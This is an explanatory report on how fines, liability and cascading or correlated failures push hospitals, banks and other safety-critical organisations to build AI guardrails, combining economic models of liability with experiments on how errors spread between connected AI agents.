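# Penalties and cascading failures as drivers of AI guardrails in safety-critical sectors

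## What penalties, cascading failures and guardrails are

An AI guardrail is a technical or procedural limit that prevents, stops or contains a harmful action by an AI system. Hospitals, banks, vehicle makers and power companies have two broad reasons to install guardrails. The law can make them pay for breaking a rule or injuring someone, and a single error can spread through connected systems and do far more damage than it did at first. Evidence is needed to establish whether either reason leads organisations to build guardrails rather than just write policies about them, and the answer may differ between sectors.

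Suppose a hospital runs two AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task, act on other software, check the result and repeat. The first agent reads a patient's notes and records a dose of 50 milligrams where the notes say 5.0. The second agent orders the drug at that dose without checking it against the notes. The hospital bought both agents from a company that sells the same product to two hundred other hospitals, and the product misreads doses written this way in all of them.

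The company here is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or places it on the market. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, makes nearly the same distinction, but it also counts a hospital as a provider if the hospital commissions an agent and puts it into service under its own name. Ordering drugs is a safety-critical deployment, meaning a use of AI in which a failure can kill or injure people or interrupt an essential service.

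The story is invented, but errors of this kind do occur in good systems. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, an agent that orders tests and prescribes drugs inside an isolated simulation of a hospital record system. MIRA diagnosed more accurately than board-certified physicians under the same conditions (87.8% against 78.1%). A physician reviewed 468 of its prescriptions and found the correct units in 460 and the correct numeric dose in 457, which leaves eleven wrong numeric doses, or about one in 43. Not all of these errors would have hurt a patient. But in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026) point out that weaknesses that look small in a test can matter clinically once a system repeats them at scale.

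### Cascading and correlated failure

A cascading failure is one in which a single fault causes others in connected parts, so that the total harm far exceeds the first fault. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that a failure spreads between AI agents when one accepts another's erroneous output as valid input, and that the consequences often broaden at each step. In the hospital, the second agent orders the drug based on the first agent's misreading, and the wrong dose might then pass to the pharmacy and from there into the discharge letter.

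The two hundred hospitals' patients, however, are at risk together because every hospital uses the same product. This is correlated failure, in which many separate users fail at once because they depend on the same model or supplier, without one failure causing the next. Researchers often discuss it as "algorithmic monoculture". *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 paper on AI forecasting errors, traces the formal version of this concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that institutions sharing one model lose the protection of having several decision-makers, since they all make the same mistakes.

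British general practice had a large correlated failure in 2016, involving ordinary software and no AI agent. QRISK2 is a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. The company TPP mistranslated some clinical codes when it built the calculator into its record system, SystmOne. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients across about 2,600 practices, some as far back as 2009. Most scores were off by too little to change anyone's treatment, and the medicines and devices regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to be low. The average practice had about a hundred slightly wrong scores, which would be very hard for its staff to notice, and only the supplier or a regulator could see the full scale of the problem.

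Cascading and correlated failures call for different remedies. A check between the two agents can stop a cascade, but it does much less against a correlated failure if every hospital buys the same check from the same company. Buying from a second supplier may help less than expected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an old experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

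Dependence on one system can also make faults easier to fix. TPP, for example, could fix QRISK2 for all 2,600 practices at once. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also doubt some of the standard objections to such dependence, chiefly the claim that it raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere, for example in hiring or lending.

### The main types of guardrail

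Six types come up again and again in designs for AI agents, and most real systems combine several.

- A hard limit puts an action out of the agent's reach, whatever the agent concludes. The ordering agent might simply lack permission to order above a drug's maximum dose. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure, lets them read live systems freely but denies them any deletion there.
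- An independent check examines an output before anything acts on it. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) a separate program intercepts each action that an agent proposes and passes it, blocks it or returns it with a correction. If the agent runs out of retries, the program blocks the action for good and alerts a human.
- Human approval holds an action until a person agrees to it. In the infrastructure design each approval covers one exact action and then expires, so an agent could not reuse a pharmacist's consent to 5 milligrams for an order of 50.
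- A circuit breaker is an automatic shutdown that trips when failures cross a threshold, such as several rejected orders in an hour. The infrastructure design trips its breaker after repeated failed repairs of the same component, after repeated refusals of permission, or when a change does not improve the problem that prompted it.
- Fallback to a safe state covers what happens next, since a hospital cannot stop prescribing because its software has stopped. When the regulator had QRISK2 disabled, an error message sent doctors to an online version, as Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported.
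- Logs record which agent did what and on what information, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. They prevent nothing by themselves, but without them nobody can say whether the reading agent or the ordering agent went wrong.

Organisations tend to choose human approval first, and it is probably the type of guardrail whose strength people most often overestimate. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons for caution: a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, the violation may have happened before the request arrives, and steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, who are hospital pharmacists, add that review becomes a formality unless the reviewer has time, the relevant information and the authority to refuse.

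### Enforceable and advisory guardrails

A guardrail is enforceable when the AI system cannot skip it and the organisation faces a consequence for not having it, such as a fine or the loss of its licence or insurance cover. An instruction telling an agent to double-check every dose fails the first condition, because nothing outside the agent intervenes if it skips the check. A dose ceiling that the agent cannot override fails the second if hospital managers can switch it off to clear a backlog and no regulator or insurer ever asks about it.

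Hospital ordering software had guardrails long before AI agents. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which a clinician can acknowledge and dismiss, from a hard stop, which blocks the order or requires a substantial step such as calling a pharmacist. Clinicians often dismiss alerts when the software lets them. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites earlier work in which they overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

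A trial at the University of Pennsylvania compared a nearly hard-stop alert with standard practice for orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic that interacts dangerously with it. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the hard-stop alerts and 13.5% of the ordinary ones. But the review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed, though none came to harm. The case suggests that a guardrail strong enough to stop dangerous orders will also block some that patients need.

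Some rules are also unsuited to automatic enforcement. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for an organisation. Software can readily enforce a rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval, but it can do little, at the moment of action, to enforce a rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly. In medicine, software can likewise enforce a maximum dose, but an authority that wants a rule such as "prescribe appropriately" to be followed has to rely on audits and human review.

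### Penalties and liability

A regulatory penalty is a fine or other sanction that an authority imposes for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm that has happened. The hospital could face either one without the other. Under *Chapter XII* of the EU AI Act, deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching a duty, and the damage people suffered is only one factor in setting the amount. So a hospital could owe a fine for poor oversight of an agent that never hurt anyone. The same chapter lets each member state decide how far authorities may fine public bodies, which include many hospitals.

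Liability comes in two main forms. Negligence requires proof that the defendant took less than reasonable care, so the patient who received 50 milligrams would have to show, for instance, that the hospital never tested the agent on its own notes. Strict liability requires proof only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that anyone was careless. The EU has extended strict liability to software developers and AI providers for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the legal site Product Law Perspective (2026). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that these rules cover injury to people but not lost money. The overdosed patient could therefore claim from a firm that sold the agent under its own brand, while a bank customer whose agent lost their savings would need another legal basis for a claim.

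In the United States, liability currently falls mostly on the deployer. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that in most states the health-care organisation is liable when an AI tool fails a patient. Anderson also described a "standoff" between hospitals and AI developers over who will be responsible for AI agents.

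Fines, negligence liability and strict liability create different incentives, at least in principle. A fine encourages compliance with the written rule, even if the rule is useless. Negligence liability encourages care that a defendant can prove, which gives a hospital a reason to keep logs. Strict liability encourages providers to reduce injuries, however they do it.

The deterrent effect of a penalty depends on its expected value, which is its size multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If authorities impose a €1 million fine on one offender in a thousand, the expected penalty is €1,000, which is less than almost any guardrail costs. Liability also gives some defendants less incentive to prevent harm because they are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they could cause. Correlated failures make this worse, since a small provider might survive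 a claim from one hospital's patients but have nothing left to pay patients at two hundred other hospitals.

### The causal claim in four links

The claim that penalties and cascading failures drive guardrails is really four claims in a row, and each can fail separately.

1. The threat is real: a regulator, a court or an accident can in fact cost the organisation something. A duty that has not yet taken effect threatens nobody with a fine today, and the human-oversight duties in the EU AI Act's *Article 14* start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.
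2. The organisation notices the threat. The people who buy and configure AI have to know about it and expect it to reach them.
3. The organisation responds with a guardrail. It could instead produce paperwork, such as a policy or a signed acknowledgement, or it could withdraw the AI system and give up its benefits.
4. The guardrail works, in the sense that it prevents more harm than it causes.

North Carolina's STOP Act, which limits opioid prescriptions, led to both guardrails and paperwork. In interviews for *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, nearly all administrators and prescribers mentioned changes to their electronic record systems after the law. Some of these changes were guardrails that could block or shape a prescription, such as hard stops and default prescriptions of three, five or seven days. Others only added paperwork, through pop-ups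 that linked to the legislation or asked the prescriber to tick a box confirming compliance.

Each link depends on the one before it, so the chain can be weak even when every link seems fairly strong. If each link held 70% of the time, independently of the others, a threat would lead to a working guardrail about a quarter of the time. The presence of guardrails is also poor evidence that penalties produced them, since a hospital may add a dose check simply because its doctors would refuse to use the agent without one. Good evidence needs a comparison, either with similar organisations that faced less pressure or with the same organisations before the pressure began.

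Different kinds of evidence bear on different links in the chain from the threat of a fine or accident to the number of injuries. Statutes, court cases and enforcement records show whether the legal threat is real, and accident histories show whether the physical threat is real. Surveys, contracts and insurance terms are the best guide to what organisations notice and how they say they respond, though organisations may describe themselves too favourably. Economic models predict when a guardrail is the cheapest response to a threat, but they cannot show that organisations behave as predicted. Experiments on AI systems test whether a guardrail works, usually in a laboratory. Studies of penalties in older industries come closest to testing the whole chain, but when the effect is small they seldom show which link failed.

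## Economic models of when penalties lead firms to add guardrails

Economists usually assume that a firm will add a guardrail if it costs less than the fines and damages the firm expects it to prevent. The idea goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, which modelled offenders as weighing the gain from an offence against the expected penalty. Economists can use the same reasoning to make fairly exact predictions about which firms will add guardrails to their AI systems, most of which require only simple arithmetic.

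### The basic calculation

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident with €200 million of harm. A guardrail costing €2 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%, reducing expected harm from €4 million a year to €1 million. The guardrail is worth having because it saves society €3 million a year, which is more than it costs.

The company, however, counts only what it would have to pay itself. If C is the yearly cost of the guardrail, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without it and with it, and L is the company's own loss in an accident, then the company buys when

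C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

A company that has to pay for all the harm buys the guardrail because it saves 1.5% of €200 million, or €3 million. It breaks even at a loss of about €133 million, so it buys the guardrail only if it expects to pay for at least two-thirds of the harm.

The company might expect to pay for less than the full harm because some victims never claim. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank login a criminal steals using an AI system may never learn that AI was involved. If victims recover only half the harm, the guardrail saves the company €1.5 million, which is less than it costs, so the company declines it.

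The company may also be judgment-proof. If it has only €50 million to lose, the guardrail saves it 1.5% of that, or €0.75 million a year. A rich, well-run company can be judgment-proof if the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that some AI accidents could bankrupt even the richest developers.

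### Negligence and the Hand formula

The calculation so far applies to strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if a court decides that it should have had the guardrail. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic test in a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Economists compare the burden with the reduction in expected harm that the precaution brings. The guardrail costs €2 million and prevents €3 million of expected harm, so a company without it is negligent.

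A guardrail saves a company more under negligence than under strict liability. A company that has the guardrail has taken reasonable care and owes nothing even if an accident happens, so the guardrail removes the whole 2% chance of paying instead of 1.5 percentage points of it. The judgment-proof company now saves €1 million instead of €0.75 million. That is still too little to justify the purchase, but the break-even point falls from €133 million of assets to €100 million. Negligence therefore gives firms between those two points a financial reason to buy the guardrail, provided that courts recognise it as reasonable care and victims can prove it was missing.

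### Fines and inspections

A company can be fined for lacking a guardrail even if no accident occurs. Suppose an inspector visits the company in one year out of ten and always notices a missing guardrail. The expected fine is then a tenth of the stated fine, so spending €2 million on the guardrail saves the company money only if the stated fine exceeds €20 million. The EU AI Act's 3% ceiling exceeds €20 million only for a company with a turnover above roughly €670 million.

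A smaller fine is enough if liability already gives the company some reason to add guardrails. The company with €50 million to lose expects to save €0.75 million in damages, so the expected fine only has to cover the remaining €1.25 million, which any fine above €12.5 million does. More frequent inspections also reduce the fine needed. With one visit every two years, a fine just above €4 million is enough even without liability.

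Becker's framework tends to favour large fines over frequent inspections, because inspections cost public money and raising a fine does not. But the judgment-proof problem applies to fines too. A company with assets of €10 million cannot pay a €20 million fine, and no fine will lead it to add guardrails unless inspectors visit in at least about one year in five.

The company may also satisfy the inspector without buying the guardrail. If a €50,000 policy document is enough, the company will write that instead. The model therefore predicts that companies will produce paperwork wherever inspectors check paperwork, and that a higher fine would only make the paperwork more thorough.

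### How a cascade widens the gap

If the accident spreads through connected systems and does €2 billion of harm instead of €200 million, with the same probabilities, the guardrail saves society €30 million a year. How much it saves the company depends on the company's assets, even if the company is strictly liable and every victim claims in full.

| Company's assets | Yearly saving if the harm is €200 million | Yearly saving if the harm is €2 billion |
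|---|---|---|
| €2 billion or more | €3 million | €30 million |
| €500 million | €3 million | €7.5 million |
| €50 million | €0.75 million | €0.75 million |

The threat of a cascade gives the largest company a strong reason to buy guardrails. It gives the smallest company no additional reason, even though the gap between what society saves and what the company saves grows from €2.25 million to €29.25 million a year. The middle company buys the €2 million guardrail with or without the threat of a cascade, but it would refuse a better one costing €10 million, which would be well worth having against a €2 billion cascade.

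Correlated failures widen the gap in the same way, since €10 million of harm at each of 200 hospitals also totals €2 billion.

Companies may also pay a smaller share of the harm when an accident is large. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they regard "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability as unfair. If victims of the €2 billion cascade recovered only 5% of their losses, the guardrail would save even the richest company only €1.5 million a year, so the company would not add it.

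### Liability compared with safety regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked in two 1984 articles when society should control risks through liability and when through safety rules. Liability has the advantage where firms know more than regulators about their own risks and precautions. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit every firm. Safety rules have the advantage where firms could not pay for the harm they might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is widely spread or hard to trace.

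AI systems in hospitals or power grids seem to have some features that favour liability and others that favour rules. Providers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. If a regulator required every company to install the guardrail, some would spend €5 million to prevent only €3 million of harm. But cascading failures favour rules, because firms cannot pay for the damage and victims cannot trace its source.

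Shavell concluded that regulation and liability usually work best together. The regulator sets a minimum standard, somewhat lower than it would without liability, and the prospect of damages leads firms with more at stake to exceed it. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for advanced AI, and add that safety rules strengthen lawsuits because courts treat a breach as powerful evidence of negligence. Obeying the rules does not usually protect a firm from being sued.

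### Provider and deployer

In most deployments, either the AI model's provider or the firm that deploys it could pay for the guardrail. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each deployer over a fee. Each deployer can add its own safety training, and the deployers then compete for customers. In the basic version, only the deployers lose money when the language model causes an accident, through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider still has a reason to invest, because deployers will pay more for a safer model.

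But the provider may invest too little, because bargaining lets its customers keep some of the value of a safer model. The deployers would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates only for itself. Competition leads the deployers, by contrast, to generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profits.

The provider's safety spending can also replace the deployer's, and vice versa. Suppose each hospital wants 100 units of safety training and the provider supplies 60, so each hospital adds 40. If a regulator makes the provider supply 80, each hospital cuts its own to 20 and the total stays at 100. In Tsoy's equations, a required minimum never reduces safety, but it raises the total only when it exceeds what the market would have reached anyway. A minimum that high also cuts profits, and a very strict one could lead deployers to give up the AI or the provider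 to leave the market. Higher fines for accidents similarly raise safety and cut profits.

Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from deployers to the provider would change only the fee the provider charges its customers, which would rise to cover the damages it now expected to pay. However, the model assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risk. It covers routine errors that become rarer with more training data, so it is little help in understanding accidents that could bankrupt a firm.

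*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds that who pays can matter a great deal. In its model, an expert, such as a physician, uses an AI system to choose between a safe action and a risky one. The expert can pay to check the AI's output, which catches some outputs based on false information.

An expert who is liable for harm checks and chooses as society would want. But the developer then has no reason to improve the system, because buyers cannot see its accuracy and will not pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little and take risks at the developer's expense. Making the expert liable is better only if it leads the expert to check and the system is still inaccurate enough for checking to be valuable.

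De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their model with a risky action that brings a benefit of 4 and has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20, and a check that costs 0.2 and catches 80% of false outputs. With these values, the formulas imply that a liable expert checks favourable recommendations when the system's starting reliability is between about 14% and 89%. Developer liability becomes the better rule at about 65%, when the expert would still be checking. The values are invented, so these thresholds do not apply to any real product, but they suggest that making hospitals liable could be right for an early AI system and wrong for a more reliable successor.

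De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the expert checked the output. The expert then has a reason to check too often in order to pass on the liability, and courts would need proof that the check took place. The rule also stops working once the system is good enough that nobody checks it, because the developer then faces no liability and stops investing.

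The two models differ mainly in what buyers can see. In Tsoy's model, the provider chooses its investment before negotiating the price, which reflects that investment. De Chiara and colleagues likewise find that if accuracy were public, making the expert liable would work best for both investment and checking. Independent published tests of AI systems might therefore improve safety as much as changing who is liable. Neither model covers judgment-proof firms, and De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that if either side could not pay in full, the best rule would change and might have to include regulation in advance.

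### Whether liability is enough

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that liability should be the main tool for governing AI. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) reasons that safety rules require society to agree beforehand on how large the risks are, whereas damages depend on the harm that actually happens. Weil prefers strict liability to negligence because courts tend to apply negligence narrowly. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In an AI case, Weil expects them to ask whether the company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

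Even with the €2 million guardrail, the company's agent causes €1 million of expected harm a year, so running it with the guardrail costs society €3 million. If the agent earns the company €2.5 million, society would be better off without it. Under strict liability, the company bears the full €3 million and withdraws the agent, but under negligence it pays only for the guardrail and so keeps the agent running.

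Ramakrishnan disagrees on both the law and the economics. Courts can find a company negligent for releasing a product at all, and have said this applies to drugs too harmful for anyone to take. Strict liability also leaves out benefits to people who do not pay the company. If the agent brings €1 million a year of such benefits, withdrawing it leaves society €0.5 million worse off. Weil proposes subsidising useful AI directly, but Ramakrishnan doubts a subsidy could be precise enough, because a developer would still have a reason to block any individual capability that might lead to a claim.

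I think this part of the dispute is hard to settle in general because it depends on the size of the outside benefits.

 The sharper disagreement concerns harm too large for anyone to pay.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI replying to van der Merwe and colleagues, Weil accepts that courts could never enforce a damages award for such a catastrophe, but argues that they could adjust the law to make up for this. They could impose punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the victim lost, after smaller accidents that came close to something much worse. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes this as a way to "pull forward" liability, so that a company expects to pay roughly as much as the harm it expects to cause.

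The company with €50 million in assets and a 2% yearly chance of a €2 billion cascade would leave €1.95 billion of the damages unpaid, or an expected €39 million a year. Suppose the same fault also causes a small incident, with €1 million of harm, in 40% of years without the guardrail and 10% with it. To make up the full €39 million, a court would have to add €97.5 million to the damages for each small incident, which the company could not pay either.

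A much smaller award would still change the company's decision. If punitive damages were €9 million per incident, installing the guardrail would cut the company's expected payments by €2.7 million a year, which is more than the guardrail costs. The ratio of punitive to ordinary damages would also stay in single digits, and the US Supreme Court said in a 2003 case that few awards should exceed that range. But an award of this size would not persuade the company to buy a €20 million guardrail, even if society would gain from one. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount such a company can pay. Harvard College (2026) lists it as part of Weil's framework, with requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

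Weil concedes that a company might find a cheap way to prevent small incidents without reducing the risk of a cascade. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on whether measures that prevent the small harm also tend to prevent the large one. That is reasonable, but a court would have to estimate something that AI researchers may not know. In another post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that the method has trouble with catastrophes that give no warning, and that liability cannot cover the harm a leading lab does by pushing its rivals to hurry.

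Ramakrishnan considers liability alone inadequate and in some ways harmful. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm if it takes no precautions. A $10 million safety programme would cut the chance to 1%, a $50 million programme to 0.5% and a $200 million programme to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the cheapest programme is best for the developer because its expected cost, including the 1% chance of losing all its assets, is $60 million, compared with $75 million and $205 million for the other two.

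Negligence improves on this if a court would accept the $50 million programme as reasonable care, because the developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing more. But even negligence could not make the $200 million programme worthwhile, because the developer's expected loss with no precautions is only $100 million. Ramakrishnan uses the example to favour negligence over strict liability. It supports that preference, but it also shows that both rules can give developers far too little reason to take precautions.

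Liability can also discourage a company from looking for risks. If a developer tests its model and finds a danger, a victim may be able to use the results to prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious for AI because society depends on developers to discover what their systems can do. Weil's proposal might make the problem worse, since large awards for near misses would give companies more reason not to look for them.

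*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues from experience in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. Records probably help a company that fixes the dangers it finds and hurt one that releases the product anyway. But a company has to decide whether to test before it knows how expensive the fix will be.

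A company close to bankruptcy may become even more reckless. If it has already caused more harm than it can pay for, another accident costs it almost nothing, while a risky new product might earn enough to save it. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and Ramakrishnan warns that an AI developer in that position might race even faster to build more powerful systems.

Strict liability could penalise guardrails. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, notes that American law treats a product as malfunctioning when it departs from what its maker intended. A safety measure is intended to prevent all accidents, so any accident it fails to prevent could count as a malfunction, however good the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". A company might avoid this liability by not installing the safety measure.

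Legislators could correct some of these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and personal liability for directors who did not hire independent auditors before a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make the most advanced developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It argues that one failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. That is a good reason for a strong deterrent, but damages of that size are also the hardest to collect.

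In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 they were emerging, and Ramakrishnan now considers regulation in advance urgent. Based on the models, this position seems stronger for accidents whose damage exceeds a firm's assets, because an inspector can require a guardrail from a company that could never pay for the damage from a cascading failure. The case for relying mainly on liability is much better for smaller accidents with identifiable victims.

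### What the models can and cannot show

These models show which conditions must hold for a penalty to lead to a guardrail, but not how often they hold, because nobody knows the true probabilities of most AI accidents. If the managers of a rich company believe that the yearly chance of an accident is 0.5% rather than 2%, and that the guardrail would cut it by the same three-quarters, they expect to save only €0.75 million. They will decline the guardrail, just as the company with €50 million to lose does. A larger fine for accidents may have little effect on managers who think accidents will not happen.

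The models can also underestimate how many guardrails firms will buy when they leave out reputation. A company whose victims recover only half of the €200 million would still install the guardrail if it expected an accident to cost it another €35 million in lost customers. De Chiara and colleagues include reputation in their model for this reason, and find that it can lead an expert to check an AI system even when someone else is liable.

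Most of the models also assume that a guardrail reduces risk by a known amount and does no harm. The second assumption can be wrong, as when the hard-stop alerts at the University of Pennsylvania delayed drugs that four patients needed. If the €2 million guardrail also caused €1.5 million of harm a year by blocking useful actions, society would be better off without it, and a fine large enough to make every company install it would be a mistake.

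The models make testable predictions. They predict that firms with more to lose will install more guardrails than firms with little to lose, and that more frequent inspections will lead firms to add guardrails even where higher fines do not.

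## Experiments on how errors spread between AI systems and how to stop them

In the economic models, the effect of a guardrail is a known number, such as a fall in the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. Experiments on AI agents can measure such effects, at least for small errors in a laboratory. They can also test whether errors spread between agents as easily as people fear, though the results on that question conflict.

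### One-way pipelines

The simplest multi-agent system is a pipeline, in which each agent passes its work to the next. If a pipeline has twenty steps, each 98% reliable, and nothing catches the errors, all twenty steps succeed in about 67% of runs (0.98²⁰). Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent* that a hundred steps have only a 37% chance of all succeeding, even if each is 99% reliable.

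Catching errors early makes a pipeline much more reliable. If a check after every step found and repaired half the errors, each step would effectively be 99% reliable, and the twenty-step pipeline would succeed about 82% of the time.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the result. Real agents sometimes repair an earlier mistake, so the formula overstates the chance of failure. Agents can also fail together for the same reason, which matters most when several of them are supposed to check one another.

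### A model of spread between connected agents

Agents that read one another's messages over several rounds need a different model, because an error can return to the agent that made it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one that resembles models of infectious disease. In each round, an agent that relies on a false claim has probability β of passing it to each agent that reads its messages, and probability δ of dropping it.

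Suppose each agent reads the messages of n others, and each currently has the same probability s of relying on the claim. In the next round that probability is

(1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − β × s)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance that an agent had the error and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not have the error but picked it up from at least one other agent.

While the error is still rare, it grows if

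β × ρ > δ

where ρ measures how connected the agents are. (Mathematically, ρ is the spectral radius of the matrix recording which agent reads which.) If every agent reads every other, ρ is the number of agents minus one.

For a decentralised system of this sort, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. Three agents that all read one another have a ρ of 2, so β × ρ is 0.74, about thirty times the correction rate, δ. If each agent starts with a 10% chance of relying on the error, the chance rises to 16% after one round, 26% after two, 38% after three and 54% after four. To stop the growth, δ would have to rise above 0.74, so that agents dropped the error about three times out of four each round, or the chance of passing it on would have to fall from 37% to about 1%.

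Larger groups are harder to protect. The researchers fitted their values on five agents, for which ρ is 4 and β × ρ is 1.48. Correction alone could not stop early growth in that group, because the rate at which agents drop errors cannot exceed 1, or 100% of the time. A guardrail would have to reduce β, for example by checking messages before other agents read them.

However, these numbers are weak evidence about real mistakes. They come from 20 trials in which the "error" was a meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as infected if it repeated it. Agents had no reason to drop the codeword, because it could not be false. The estimate of δ therefore gives little idea of how often agents would correct a wrong drug dose, and β could be just as far off.

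The criterion also does not cover one-way chains, such as the hospital's reading agent and ordering agent. In a chain, no agent's output comes back to it, so ρ is zero and β × ρ can never exceed δ. The criterion tests whether an error can keep circulating, but an error can pass down a chain without doing so. In the same experiment, the codeword had reached 92% of the agents in a five-agent chain by the fifth round. With the β of 0.92 that the researchers estimated for the chain, an error would survive four handoffs 72% of the time on a single pass.

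A newer model, presented by Yu, Lu and colleagues in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), does cover chains. They run the same task with and without a planted error, measure how much each agent's input and output change, and use this to estimate how strongly each agent passes errors on. They then multiply these estimates along every path through the workflow and add up the results. On three Qwen language models, their predictions of which conditions would be most affected had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored what happened between input and output. However, the model predicts how much an error will change the final text, and a large change is not always dangerous.

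### How often errors spread in practice

Xie and colleagues also tested teams of three or four agents built with six widely used software frameworks. They gave the first agent, or the coordinating agent, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents came to rely on it. Every agent did in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the error.

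In teams with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent in both frameworks tested, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 16% of agents in one framework and 10% in the other. Correcting an error at the second step meant undoing one round of contaminated work, while correcting it at the sixth meant undoing nearly four.

But the notice was part of an agent's standing instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When the researchers put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it reached the final output in fewer than 12% of runs, and often in none, for nearly every combination of framework and task. The exception was MetaGPT on multi-step logic and calculation problems, at 47%. An error in the standing instructions of a hospital's agents may therefore be more dangerous than the same error in one patient's notes.

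Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that chains of agents tend to remove errors. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including DNA and the Roman Empire, and scored each answer for unsupported claims on a scale from 0 to 1. In three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the unsupported claims they received and made only 7.3% worse.

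The final answers may have been better simply because a more cautious model wrote them. The models seem to have worked in a fixed order, since GPT-5.3's average over the whole study exactly matches the average for first position, and LLaMA-3-70B's exactly matches the score for third position. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, and in 15.2% of cases the next agent deleted a claim or "overcorrected" it. A chain that removes doubtful statements will sometimes remove true ones, which in a hospital could include a patient's allergy.

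Errors are also hard to measure, since researchers often use an AI model to judge the agents' messages. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a study in which three agents planned a trip with errors planted in their instructions. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge had counted the report as a new error. This flaw would make agents that report mistakes appear to make more of them.

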